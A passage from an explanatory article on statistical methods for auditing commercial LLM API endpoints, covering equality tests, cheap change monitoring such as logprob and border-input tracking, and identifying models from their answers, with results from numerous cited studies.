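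The figures in the table come from comparing tokens. Many endpoints return only finished text, so an outside tester has to compare characters instead, which lowers the test's power. For Llama-3 8B, power fell from 79 to 30 percent against the eight-bit copy and from 93 to 38 percent against the four-bit one. Collecting 50 answers per prompt instead of 10 raised the power of the character comparison to 96 and 100 percent, and Gao and colleagues estimate that an audit of that size would have cost less than $5.

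The test also detected changes in training and temperature. When Llama-3 8B had been fine-tuned for a single pass on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text. When the endpoint ran at a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1, the test detected the difference in at least 97 percent of trials.

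Swaps of one whole model for another were usually easier to detect than quantization, except within the Llama family. Power was lowest for replacing Llama-3.1 70B with the 8B version, which would save a provider a lot of money. The test would detect that swap 53 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the reverse. The MMD is the same in both directions, but the researchers estimated chance variation from the reference model's answers alone, which probably explains the gap.

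### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 endpoints: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from the search company Perplexity, two from the chip maker Groq and one from the hosting company Fireworks AI. The other five providers passed on every model tested. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded one of those five, Together AI. The researchers disclose this in the paper and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

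An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, at a significance level of 1 percent, in at least half of ten repeated tests. Some differences were large. Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers did.

A pass was much weaker evidence than a failure. When the researchers ran the same audit on their own altered copies, it caught the four-bit versions every time. It never caught the eight-bit version of Llama-3 8B, and it caught the eight-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B only 12 percent of the time. A host could have served either model at eight bits and probably passed.

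Endpoints that failed the audit did not always give worse answers. On 20 programming problems, Meta's full-precision Llama-3.1 8B was right 67 percent of the time. The test flagged four hosts' versions of the model on the same problems, and those versions scored 68 percent (Fireworks AI), 52 percent (Amazon), 26 percent (Groq) and 6 percent (Perplexity). These accuracy figures are shaky, since Meta's own weights at 16 bits scored only 39 percent. Across all the pairs of deployments the researchers compared, the MMD explained about 39 percent of the variation in the size of the accuracy gap, and it could not show which deployment was more accurate. The researchers suggest inspecting the answers by hand when the MMD is large, which makes sense for tasks that no program can grade.

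The audit describes the endpoints as they were in July and August 2024, when the researchers collected the answers. One provider, Anyscale, closed its endpoints during the collection.

### Ranking each answer against a local copy

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once and runs the rest of the test on a local copy of the model.

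1. The tester sends 100 different prompts to the endpoint and keeps one answer to each.
2. The local copy answers every prompt 100 times.
3. The tester scores all the answers by how predictable the local copy finds them. At each position, the local copy ranks every token in its vocabulary from most to least probable. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so an answer made up entirely of first choices scores zero.
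4. For each prompt, the tester calculates the share of local answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random.

If the endpoint runs the same model in the same way, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones, and the 100 shares should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard method from the 1920s, measures how uneven they are. Sort the n shares from smallest to largest and call them r_1 to r_n. The statistic is

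ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i]²

The first term in the brackets is where the i-th share would fall if the shares were evenly spaced. With four prompts, those positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are close to them and give ω² of about 0.02. Shares of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61, which a tester might see if the endpoint kept returning tokens to which the local copy assigns low probability.

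Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with the MMD test on real users' questions, allowing each 100 requests to the endpoint. They varied the share of answers that came from a quantized copy, from none to all, and averaged each test's power over that range. For four-bit copies of small Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, the rank test averaged 39, 64 and 59 percent, and the MMD test 21, 63 and 50 percent. For eight-bit copies, neither test averaged more than 16 percent on any model.

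The rank test is therefore somewhat more sensitive for the same number of paid requests, but it needs a local copy of the model that can output the probability of every token. A company can therefore use the test only for open-weight models that it has the hardware to run.

### Compressed and mixed models

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognize a model's writing. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this on four models and their eight-bit quantized copies, with 10,000 training answers from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7 to 51.7 percent, not noticeably better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier was about 98 percent accurate at telling different models apart, and around 80 percent accurate at telling larger and smaller models in one series apart. A single answer seems to contain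 very little evidence of quantization.

Equality testing has an advantage here because it compares whole collections of answers and can add up differences too slight to see in a single answer. But when Cai and colleagues applied the MMD test to eight-bit copies of smaller models, its power stayed below 20 percent and was usually close to the 5 percent false-alarm rate. Its power was much higher on 70-billion-parameter models, as the table above shows.

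That advantage disappeared when only some of the answers came from the substitute. With a fifth of them from an eight-bit copy and the rest from the genuine 70-billion-parameter model, power fell to about 5 percent. The formula for the MMD shows why. If a share s of the answers to each prompt comes from a substitute A, then

MMD(P, Q) = s² × MMD(P, A)

A substitute model that supplies 20 percent of the answers produces only 4 percent of the discrepancy it would produce if it supplied all of them. Detecting it just as reliably takes roughly 25 times as many answers, or more than 6,000 from each side for the 250-answer test. Such mixtures can also arise by accident, as when Anthropic's routers misdirected some requests for Claude Sonnet 4.

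Benchmark scores were no better at revealing compression. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and its eight-bit version scored 77.8 percent. Cai and colleagues consider logprobs the strongest evidence available through software, when the provider returns them.

### When a real difference is harmless

A rejection means the two sets of answers probably come from different distributions, but it doesn't identify the cause, which may be trivial. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on an endpoint run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the MMD test rejected the endpoint in every trial and the rank test in 19 percent. The endpoint was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one place, so the Hamming kernel found few matches. With the space restored, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to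 21 percent.

Changes to the system prompt also cause rejections. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on 36 open-weight models and found that each test correctly separated all 630 pairs. They then added a system prompt to five models without changing the weights. The prompt was either a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. The MMD test rejected the unchanged model in 10 of the 15 cases, and the rank test did so in 8. With only the single space added, the MMD test rejected three of the five models.

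Wang and colleagues count these as false positives because the weights were the same. That is fair if the test is meant to detect whether the provider swapped the model. But a deployer that wants to know whether its product will behave as before might still want the warning, since a hidden customer-service prompt could affect every answer.

Their own test compares the model's choice of tools instead of its text. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as sending an email through Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo, and measures how often the model picks each one. The test also separated all 630 pairs, and it rejected the unchanged model in only one of the 15 cases. Of nine commercial endpoints for open-weight models, it accepted seven, while the MMD test accepted one and the rank test two. Nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right. But five of the nine endpoints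 reported more input tokens than the researchers had sent, a sign of a hidden system prompt, and the tool test accepted four of those five. Any deployer that can run the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can compare token counts in the same way.

Larger samples do not stop a test from falsely accusing an honest provider that uses different settings. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied services that sell access to coding agents, where the provider controls settings such as the system prompt and whether the model reasons before answering. When an honest service running Qwen3.5-27B had reasoning switched off, both the MMD test and the rank test rejected it every time. The paper also compared honest services with a single default configuration, using its own evidence from the agents' behavior. False accusations rose from 24 to 37 percent with four times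 as much data, because the settings had changed the agents' behavior and the larger sample made the difference easier to detect.

Lu and colleagues also found that some permitted settings changed the agent's behavior more than quantizing or slightly altering the weights did. A tolerance wide enough to accept the honest services would therefore also accept the altered models. The researchers propose that the parties list the permitted configurations in advance. The tester collects reference data under each one and rejects the service only if no single configuration accounts for all the evidence. With this rule, the false-accusation rate stayed below 4 percent at every sample size. However, the provider has to say which configurations it may use, and the tester has to be able to reproduce them.

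### What a pass means

A pass may mean only that the test was too weak to detect a difference, as the results for eight-bit copies show. A pass also applies only to the prompts used and the kinds of difference the test's kernel can detect. A provider that can recognize test queries can defeat any of these tests.

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, describe a way to obtain positive evidence of similarity. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that P = Q and looks for evidence against it. With enough data it will nearly always find some, because no two real systems match perfectly. An *equivalence test* starts from the opposite assumption:

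Null hypothesis: D(P, Q) ≥ θ
Alternative: D(P, Q) < θ

The null hypothesis is that D, a measure of distance such as the MMD, exceeds θ, the largest difference the tester is willing to ignore. Rejecting it is evidence that the endpoints are close enough, and the significance level limits how often the tester will wrongly reach that conclusion. The endpoints can't pass merely because the sample is small, since weak evidence doesn't reject the null hypothesis. Drug regulators use the same logic to decide whether a cheaper medicine is equivalent to an established one.

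Choosing θ is the hard part. An MMD of 0.01 has no obvious meaning for a company's customers, and judging by the 2024 accuracy figures, endpoints at similar distances from the reference can differ greatly in quality. Liu and Gandy show how to calculate the smallest margin at which the test would have a chosen level of power. The result shows what a given sample can establish, but not how much change a product can tolerate. They also found that, with a common shortcut for calculating the threshold, the test can declare different distributions equivalent too often when the margin is small. Their alternative, which resamples the data, kept that error under control but had less power.

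### Where the reference comes from

All of these tests require a set of answers that the tester trusts. For an open-weight model, the deployer can produce them by downloading the weights and running them on its own or rented hardware. For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, only the developer and its partners have the weights.

A deployer that buys a closed model through a reseller can use the developer's own endpoint as the reference. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built a cheap test for this purpose. It asks the endpoint to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, and repeats each of five such prompts 50 times. Models have different favorites, so the tester compares how often each option comes up at the reseller and at the official endpoint. A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value p_j for each prompt, and the tester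 combines the five:

T = average of tan[π(½ − p_j)]
combined p-value = ½ − arctan(T)/π

The tangent is very large when p_j is close to zero, so one prompt that reveals a difference can make the combined p-value small. If one prompt has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005.

Miao and colleagues tried the test on 16 current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, substituting each model for every other. The average p-value was below 0.005 for all 240 substitutions. For the four models whose costs they examined, a 250-request audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after spending less than a dollar once to collect 5,000 reference answers. All the substitutions replaced one named model with another, which is easier to detect than replacement with a compressed copy. The test also has the weakness described above, since a minor change of settings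 led to rejection for some models.

In a similar check, Wang and colleagues used their tool-choice test to compare nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter with the same models on OpenAI's own endpoints. They found no significant difference.

A deployer that buys directly from the developer can't check the developer against the official endpoint, so its only independent reference is a set of answers it collected earlier. Comparing new answers with old ones can reveal that the endpoint has changed, but it can't show that the endpoint was serving the advertised model when the old answers were collected. The deployer also has to collect those answers before it has any reason for suspicion, because nobody outside the provider can sample a closed model after it has been replaced.

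## Watching one endpoint for silent changes

A deployer that wants to catch silent changes has to keep testing the same endpoint, which can get expensive. An equality test that costs $5 would cost almost $44,000 a year if run every hour. At the same frequency, the much cheaper reseller audit that Miao and colleagues designed would still cost between $26 and $420 a year per endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project called DailyBench, which ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their own methods cut the cost by requesting only one token of output at a time.

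### Averaging log probabilities

The first method, *logprob tracking*, works on endpoints that return logprobs. It compares averages, which are much steadier than the individual values.

1. The tester sends the one-letter prompt "x" and requests a single token of output, along with the logprobs of the likeliest tokens.
2. The tester repeats the request at regular intervals and divides the responses into two windows, an earlier one and a later one.
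3. Within each window, the tester averages the logprob of each token. If a token is missing from some responses, the tester fills the gap with the lowest logprob in that response, because the true value can't be higher.
4. The tester measures how far the averages have moved:

S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Here n is the number of different tokens seen, and a_i and b_i are the average logprobs of token i in the two windows. If there are two tokens, and one moves from −0.50 to −0.60 and the other from −1.20 to −1.00, then S is (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. Whether 0.15 is large depends on how much the endpoint normally fluctuates. To find out, the tester runs a permutation test, shuffling the responses between the two windows as in equality testing.

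A one-token prompt can be enough to detect a change because fine-tuning or compressing a model usually alters all its weights, which shifts the probabilities even on unrelated prompts. A 33-token prompt worked only about 1 percent better than the one-token prompt "x".

To find out how small a change logprob tracking can detect, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark that creates 58 altered versions of a model. Some versions get between 1 and 512 steps of extra training on real chat conversations. Others lose a fraction of their weights or have random noise added to the weights. The researchers applied TinyChange to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared logprob tracking with equality testing and with 100 algebra questions from the MMLU exam, using ten responses per prompt from both the original and the altered model.

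| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The AUC is the chance that comparing the original model with an altered version gives a larger test statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The costs are for one new response to each prompt every hour, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Logprob tracking is clearly far cheaper than both alternatives and more accurate than equality testing. Its accuracy advantage over the MMLU questions is less certain because the intervals overlap.

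The methods differed most on small changes. Logprob tracking reliably detected the removal of a thousandth of a model's weights, the smallest amount in the benchmark. The MMLU questions became reliable only when about 6 percent of the weights were removed, and equality testing only when half were. All three methods did poorly on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as a step of ordinary fine-tuning. TinyChange includes no quantized models, but it does include models with random noise added to their weights, which resembles the rounding in quantization.

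### The 189-endpoint study

The same researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, collecting 1.7 million responses. They had no record of when any endpoint changed, so they chose a strict alert rule. Each hour they compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

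An S of 1.0 is a large shift. It means a typical token on the list has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. The field study would probably have missed many of the small changes that the method detected on TinyChange.

The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of them appeared on both the free and the paid version of an endpoint, so the number of separate events may be 35. Seven of the ten providers had at least one. The rule flagged none on 19 OpenAI endpoints, but the team monitored those for only 6.9 years combined, so a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year is still plausible.

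Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, even though their published weights don't change. This is partly because most of the endpoints served open-weight models. But closed models probably took up about a quarter of the monitoring time, so at an equal rate they would have had nine or ten of the changes, and they had only three. The difference may have more to do with the hosts than with the models, since the closed models were served by OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, and the open ones mostly by specialist hosting companies.

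The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Nobody confirmed a particular change, so the 37 are still only suspected, but because the rule was strict, most are unlikely to be due to chance.

This method doesn't work on most endpoints, since only 23 percent of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned logprobs. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support logprobs, though GPT-5.1 still returned some. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its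 own API.

### Prompts with two tied answers

A second method, *border-input tracking* (B3IT), needs only the text of the answer. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for *border inputs*, prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model can determine which of the two it outputs.

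Suppose the model can only answer with token A or token B, and A's score is 0.01 higher than B's. After a small change to the model, A's score is 0.01 lower. At a temperature of 1, A's share of the answers falls from 50.25 to 49.75 percent. The tester would need roughly 157,000 answers from each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop at the 5 percent significance level. At a temperature of 0.01, the server divides the scores by 0.01, which makes the gap a hundred times larger. A's share then falls from 73 to 27 percent, and about 15 answers from each side are enough.

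Low temperature helps only when the tokens are close to a tie. If p is A's share of the answers and d is a small shift in the gap between the scores, the resulting change in p, relative to the random variation in one answer, is

signal-to-noise ratio = (d / T) × √(p(1 − p))

In an exact tie, p is ½, so the ratio is d/(2T) and grows without limit as T approaches zero. If A is clearly ahead, 1 − p shrinks exponentially as T falls, which outweighs the growth of 1/T. The ratio therefore goes to zero, and the model gives the same answer before and after the change. The researchers prove a version of this result for any number of tokens.

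Exact ties should almost never occur between continuous scores. In practice they are common, because computers round the scores and the varying load on the server tips close calls one way or the other. This makes border inputs easy to find:

1. The tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token.
2. The tester sends five of these border inputs 50 times each and records how often each token comes up.
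3. At every later check, the tester sends each border input three times and compares the answers with the reference.

The simplest way to compare the two sets of answers is to raise an alarm whenever a token appears in only one of them. That works with large samples, but with three answers per prompt it causes too many false alarms. Even if the model hasn't changed, a prompt whose answers split 50:50 between two tokens gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, so at least one of five such prompts would do so in about three checks out of four. In their experiments, the researchers instead used the *total variation distance*, averaged over the five prompts. With two tokens, this distance is the difference in one token's share between the two sets.

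On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method, equality testing at temperature zero, scored 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 for models fine-tuned for only one step. Logprob tracking costs $0.14 a year, but that covers one request an hour, while B3IT's $2.20 covers 15.

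### Border inputs on commercial endpoints

The researchers searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. Using 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 76 percent of the endpoints, or 78 percent if they included models that had to reason before answering. They chose cheap endpoints, with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, so the figures may not apply to the most expensive models.

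The team did its monitoring for changes earlier, on a different set of 93 candidates rather than on these 131 endpoints. Of the 93, 53 had border inputs. The team checked those 53 once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A change counted as lasting if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

One of the eight has a clear explanation. On 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters. The company had announced this publicly, as Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, so the change was not strictly silent. But a deployer that didn't read the changelog would have received a new model under the old name. Two more of the eight involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 on other hosts. Together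 AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, so those hosts may have made the same swap.

B3IT needs a temperature near zero, which some newer models no longer allow. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the model ignores temperature settings, and OpenRouter gives the same warning for Claude Opus 4.7. A request for temperature zero may therefore run at the default temperature without returning an error, and border inputs lose most of their sensitivity at that temperature.

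The method also requires access to the first token the model produces. On Amazon Bedrock, it failed for two of OpenAI's open-weight models because the service hid their reasoning. Turning reasoning off avoids this problem where the provider permits it. According to OpenAI, users can turn it off for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Setting an alert threshold

At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, hourly tests on 189 endpoints would produce about 227 false alarms a day. To expect only one false alarm a year across all the endpoints, a tester would have to ignore any p-value above about 6 in 10 million. Logprob tracking with ten responses per group can't produce a p-value that small. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 responses into two groups of ten, and swapping the groups gives the same S, so the smallest possible p-value is about 1 in 92,000. The tester needs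 larger windows and a very large number of shuffles, or a different kind of rule, such as the 12-standard-deviation one.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) monitored an AI judge, a model that grades another model's answers, for changes in how it graded. A common approach is to test whether the average of the most recent scores has shifted, and to repeat the test whenever a new score arrives. At the 5 percent level, this repeated testing raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

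Li's alternative is an *e-process*, which stays valid however often the tester checks it. It works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose a border input has always given A and B equally often. The tester starts with one imaginary dollar, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever the answer is A, and halves it whenever the answer is B. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the tester can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance of *ever* reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, even if the betting never stops. If the endpoint changes and always answers A, the tester passes $20 after eight answers.

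To catch a shift toward B as well, the tester runs a second series of bets on B and raises both thresholds to $40. A complete switch to either token then takes ten answers to detect. The 5 percent limit holds exactly only if the bets are fair, and a tester who estimated the 50:50 split from 50 reference answers could easily be off by several percentage points.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the compromise in choosing any threshold, which should limit false alarms during normal operation but still let the tester detect a real change quickly. Li also tried a Page–Hinkley detector, a classical method that adds up deviations from the average until they cross a threshold. With the threshold set high enough to keep false alarms within the limit, the detector caught one real change in the judge only 8 percent of the time.

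*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces Stability Monitor, which also accumulates evidence over repeated checks. It makes 800 short requests per check, far more than B3IT, but uses the same prompts for every endpoint. B3IT may need new border inputs after each change because the old ones may no longer be tied. The researchers tested Stability Monitor by checking a model they hosted themselves every hour. It detected switches to a different model family, a new version, different serving software and an eight-bit copy at the first check after each change. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. There were no false alarms, but the trials were too few and too short to show how often they would occur over a year.

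Stability Monitor compares each new set of answers with a fixed baseline and replaces the baseline only after an alarm. The 189-endpoint study compared each day with the one before. This method adapts to an endpoint's normal fluctuations but could miss a gradual change because no two consecutive days differ enough. A deployer could run both comparisons on the same responses without sending more requests. It could also use two thresholds, as the study did, one relative to the endpoint's usual noise and one for the smallest shift worth investigating.

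### From an alarm to a cause

Like a rejection in an equality test, an alarm doesn't show what changed. In December 2025 Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint run by Parasail, a hosting company. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had moved to another hardware provider. An outside observer would have had trouble telling this apart from a change of model.

Some endpoints vary so much that there may be no single change to find. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several hosts of the open-weight model Kimi K2. Nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint raised an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, raised none. One possible reason is that a host sends requests to machines with different hardware or software. Repeated alarms could still be a good reason to change hosts, even if the deployer never learns the cause.

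The size of a shift doesn't reliably indicate its importance. In the 189-endpoint study, one of the 37 changes was on an endpoint run by Chutes, a host, where the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer. Both of their methods can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may make no noticeable difference to customers.

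The monitor can also miss a harmful change. If a provider misroutes 0.8 percent of requests at random, as Anthropic did at the start of its August 2025 fault, a monitor that sends one request an hour has less than a one-in-five chance of reaching a wrong server on a given day. The prompt "x" is unlikely to trigger a safety classifier, so the monitor would miss any rerouting of flagged requests. A change that only makes answers shorter might not affect the first token. As with equality testing, a provider that recognizes the test prompt can defeat the monitor.

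Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend using cheap monitoring to trigger more thorough tests. After an alarm, the natural next step for a deployer is to rerun its own test questions and compare the results with earlier ones. If an AI judge grades the answers, the judge may have changed too. Li suggests keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already graded and having the judge regrade them at intervals. A change in the product can't affect these old answers, so any shift in their scores must come from the judge. The method correctly identified the judge as the source in all 60 runs where Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, and in 110 of 120 runs where Li gave the judge stricter grading instructions.

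## Identifying a model from its answers

*Change detection* compares an endpoint only with its own past behavior, so it can't help a deployer that has just signed up with a reseller. That deployer needs *verification*, which tests whether the endpoint serves the advertised model and requires trusted answers from that model. When there is no claim to test, the tester can use *identification*, which finds the closest match in a library of known models but may give a confident wrong answer if the real model isn't in it.

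### Asking the model its name

Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked 25 current models "What model are you?" ten times each through their APIs. The exact model was named in 8 percent of the answers. Another 56 percent were right but incomplete, such as "Qwen" with no version, and 36 percent were wrong. A quarter of all answers named another company's model. Claude Sonnet 5 identified itself as GPT-5 all ten times, so a consistent answer may still be wrong.

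A model can give its own name correctly only if its developer included the name in training or in the system prompt. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) traces many wrong names to fine-tuning on text from other companies' models, usually OpenAI's. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves. It attributes the errors to hallucination rather than copying, because these models answered other questions differently from the models they named. A wrong name is therefore weak evidence of substitution. One line in the system prompt can also make almost any model give any name, so a right name is weak evidence that the provider is honest.

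A model's answer about its own identity is more useful as a sample of its behavior than as a statement of fact. In the LLMmap experiments, the small model Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly gave its name as Phi. A tester who knows this can use the answers to tell the two models apart, whether or not the answers are true.

### Eight crafted questions

Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap for security testers who want to know which model a chatbot uses. It sends eight questions designed to make models answer differently. Some ask who created the model. Others ask for dangerous instructions, because each model tends to refuse in its own words whatever its system prompt. Still others mix several languages in one message. A small neural network then compares the replies with those of known models.

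The researchers trained the network on 42 models, each with 75 combinations of system prompt, randomness settings and surrounding software. They tested it on combinations that used none of those settings, and it identified the right model 95.3 percent of the time. With three questions, it was right about 90 percent of the time. It was least accurate on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85 percent, mainly because it confused that model with its fine-tuned versions.

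New models appear often, so a second version of LLMmap can add a model using only its answers, without retraining the network. It stores a numerical signature for each model and finds the one nearest to the signature of the model being tested. Accuracy was 81 percent for models that the researchers had left out of training. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on the harder task of tracing modified models to their parents, and the top match was correct in 5 of 22 cases.

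A provider can also easily recognize crafted questions. When Pasquini and colleagues had the application replace its answers to two kinds of LLMmap question, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half. They restored most of that accuracy by switching to other kinds of question.

### One-word answers

Tomáš Bruckner's method in *One Token Is Enough* uses questions any customer might send, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Across 30 requests, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, while GPT-4o's answers varied among 37, 42 and 57.

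Bruckner used ten such tasks, including a random letter, a favorite color, a city and a coin flip, and wrote each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. In July 2026 he sent the 40 prompts to 165 models on OpenRouter, usually 30 times each at a temperature of 1. The 326,047 responses cost $34.44, or about 21 cents a model.

To compare two models on one prompt, Bruckner calculates the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between their answers. Let P and Q be the two distributions and M their average:

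JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The sums run over all possible answers. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. For a coin flip, suppose one model always says heads and the other says heads half the time. M is then 75 percent heads and 25 percent tails. The first sum is 0.415 and the second 0.208, so the divergence is about 0.31.

The distance between two models is the average divergence over all prompts. The median distance is 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers, which differ by chance, and 0.46 between two different models. A tester can therefore set a threshold between these values and accept that an endpoint runs the claimed model only if its distance from the reference is below the threshold.

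A higher threshold rejects fewer honest endpoints but accepts more impostors. Researchers often summarize a test by its *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common. This rate was 7.3 percent with all 40 prompts, 10.6 percent with eight prompts (about 120 requests), and 23.3 percent with a single prompt.

These figures overstate how well the method would work for a deployer checking a new host, because the "honest" trials compared two halves of the same collection, gathered over the same period through the same mix of hosts. Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model and found a median distance of 0.23. The AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880 when the reference came from a different host.

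Ten of the 34 same-model pairs were further apart than the closest 5 percent of different-model pairs. The typical distance between different models is 0.46, so the paper is wrong to describe these ten pairs as differing more than two distinct models typically do. GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service, for example, were 0.39 apart. The ten pairs are more useful as a warning about false alarms, because a threshold that accepted only 5 percent of different-model pairs would reject 29 percent of the same-model pairs. Nobody knows how many of them involve a real substitution.

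### The models left out

Bruckner started with 342 models in OpenRouter's catalog and excluded more than half. Some were not general chat models, and others were duplicates, previews or aliases that could change during the study. The most important exclusion for a deployer is of models with a hidden reasoning phase that the customer can't turn off, such as OpenAI's o-series. The method assumes that the model produces its answer first. A model that reasons first might weigh several numbers before choosing one, which could change how often it gives each answer.

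Some models failed this condition only in practice, because certain hosts ignored the instruction to turn reasoning off. Bruckner also excluded several flagship chat endpoints that charged for 40 to 60 output tokens per visible word but showed no reasoning. The 7.3 percent error rate therefore doesn't apply to models such as GPT-6 Astra, which always reasons.

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) covers many of these models by leaving reasoning at its default setting. Parikh gave 94 models, including GPT-6 Astra, 96 requests such as "Name a smell", eight times each. Forty one-word answers were enough to identify the exact model 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent by chance.

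Part of the improvement comes from the scoring. With only one answer per question, a tester has no distribution to compare. Parikh instead calculates how likely each known model would be to give the observed answers:

score = Σ log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

For each answer, n is the number of times the known model gave it, N is the number of answers on file for that question, and V is one more than the number of different answers from all models. Suppose an endpoint answers "robin" when asked to name a bird, N is 8 and V is 20. The fraction is 0.81 if the known model always said "robin", 0.11 if it said it once and 0.01 if it never did. The added 0.1 keeps a single unusual answer from ruling a model out. On the same data, this score identified 92 percent of models from 40 answers, compared with 65 percent for Jensen–Shannon distance.

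Adding the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" lowered identification accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and a system prompt with a made-up persona lowered it by 9 to 16. The method also has no tested way to detect that a model is missing from its library.

### Families and lookalikes

Models from one developer often give similar answers. When Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbor, 59.5 percent of the assignments were right, against 18.4 percent by chance. The method worked well for the GLM and Mistral families but failed for one of Nvidia's models, a modified Llama. Its answers were closer to Qwen's, presumably because Nvidia's further training had changed them.

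The most striking match was between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and the open-weight Qwen3-235B. Their answers were 0.141 apart, about the same distance as between two halves of one model's answers. The two models were also each other's nearest neighbors on Parikh's different questions. Writer has not named a base model for Palmyra X5. The match gives customers a good reason to ask Writer about one, but similar answers do not prove that one model derives from the other.

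### How many alarms are real

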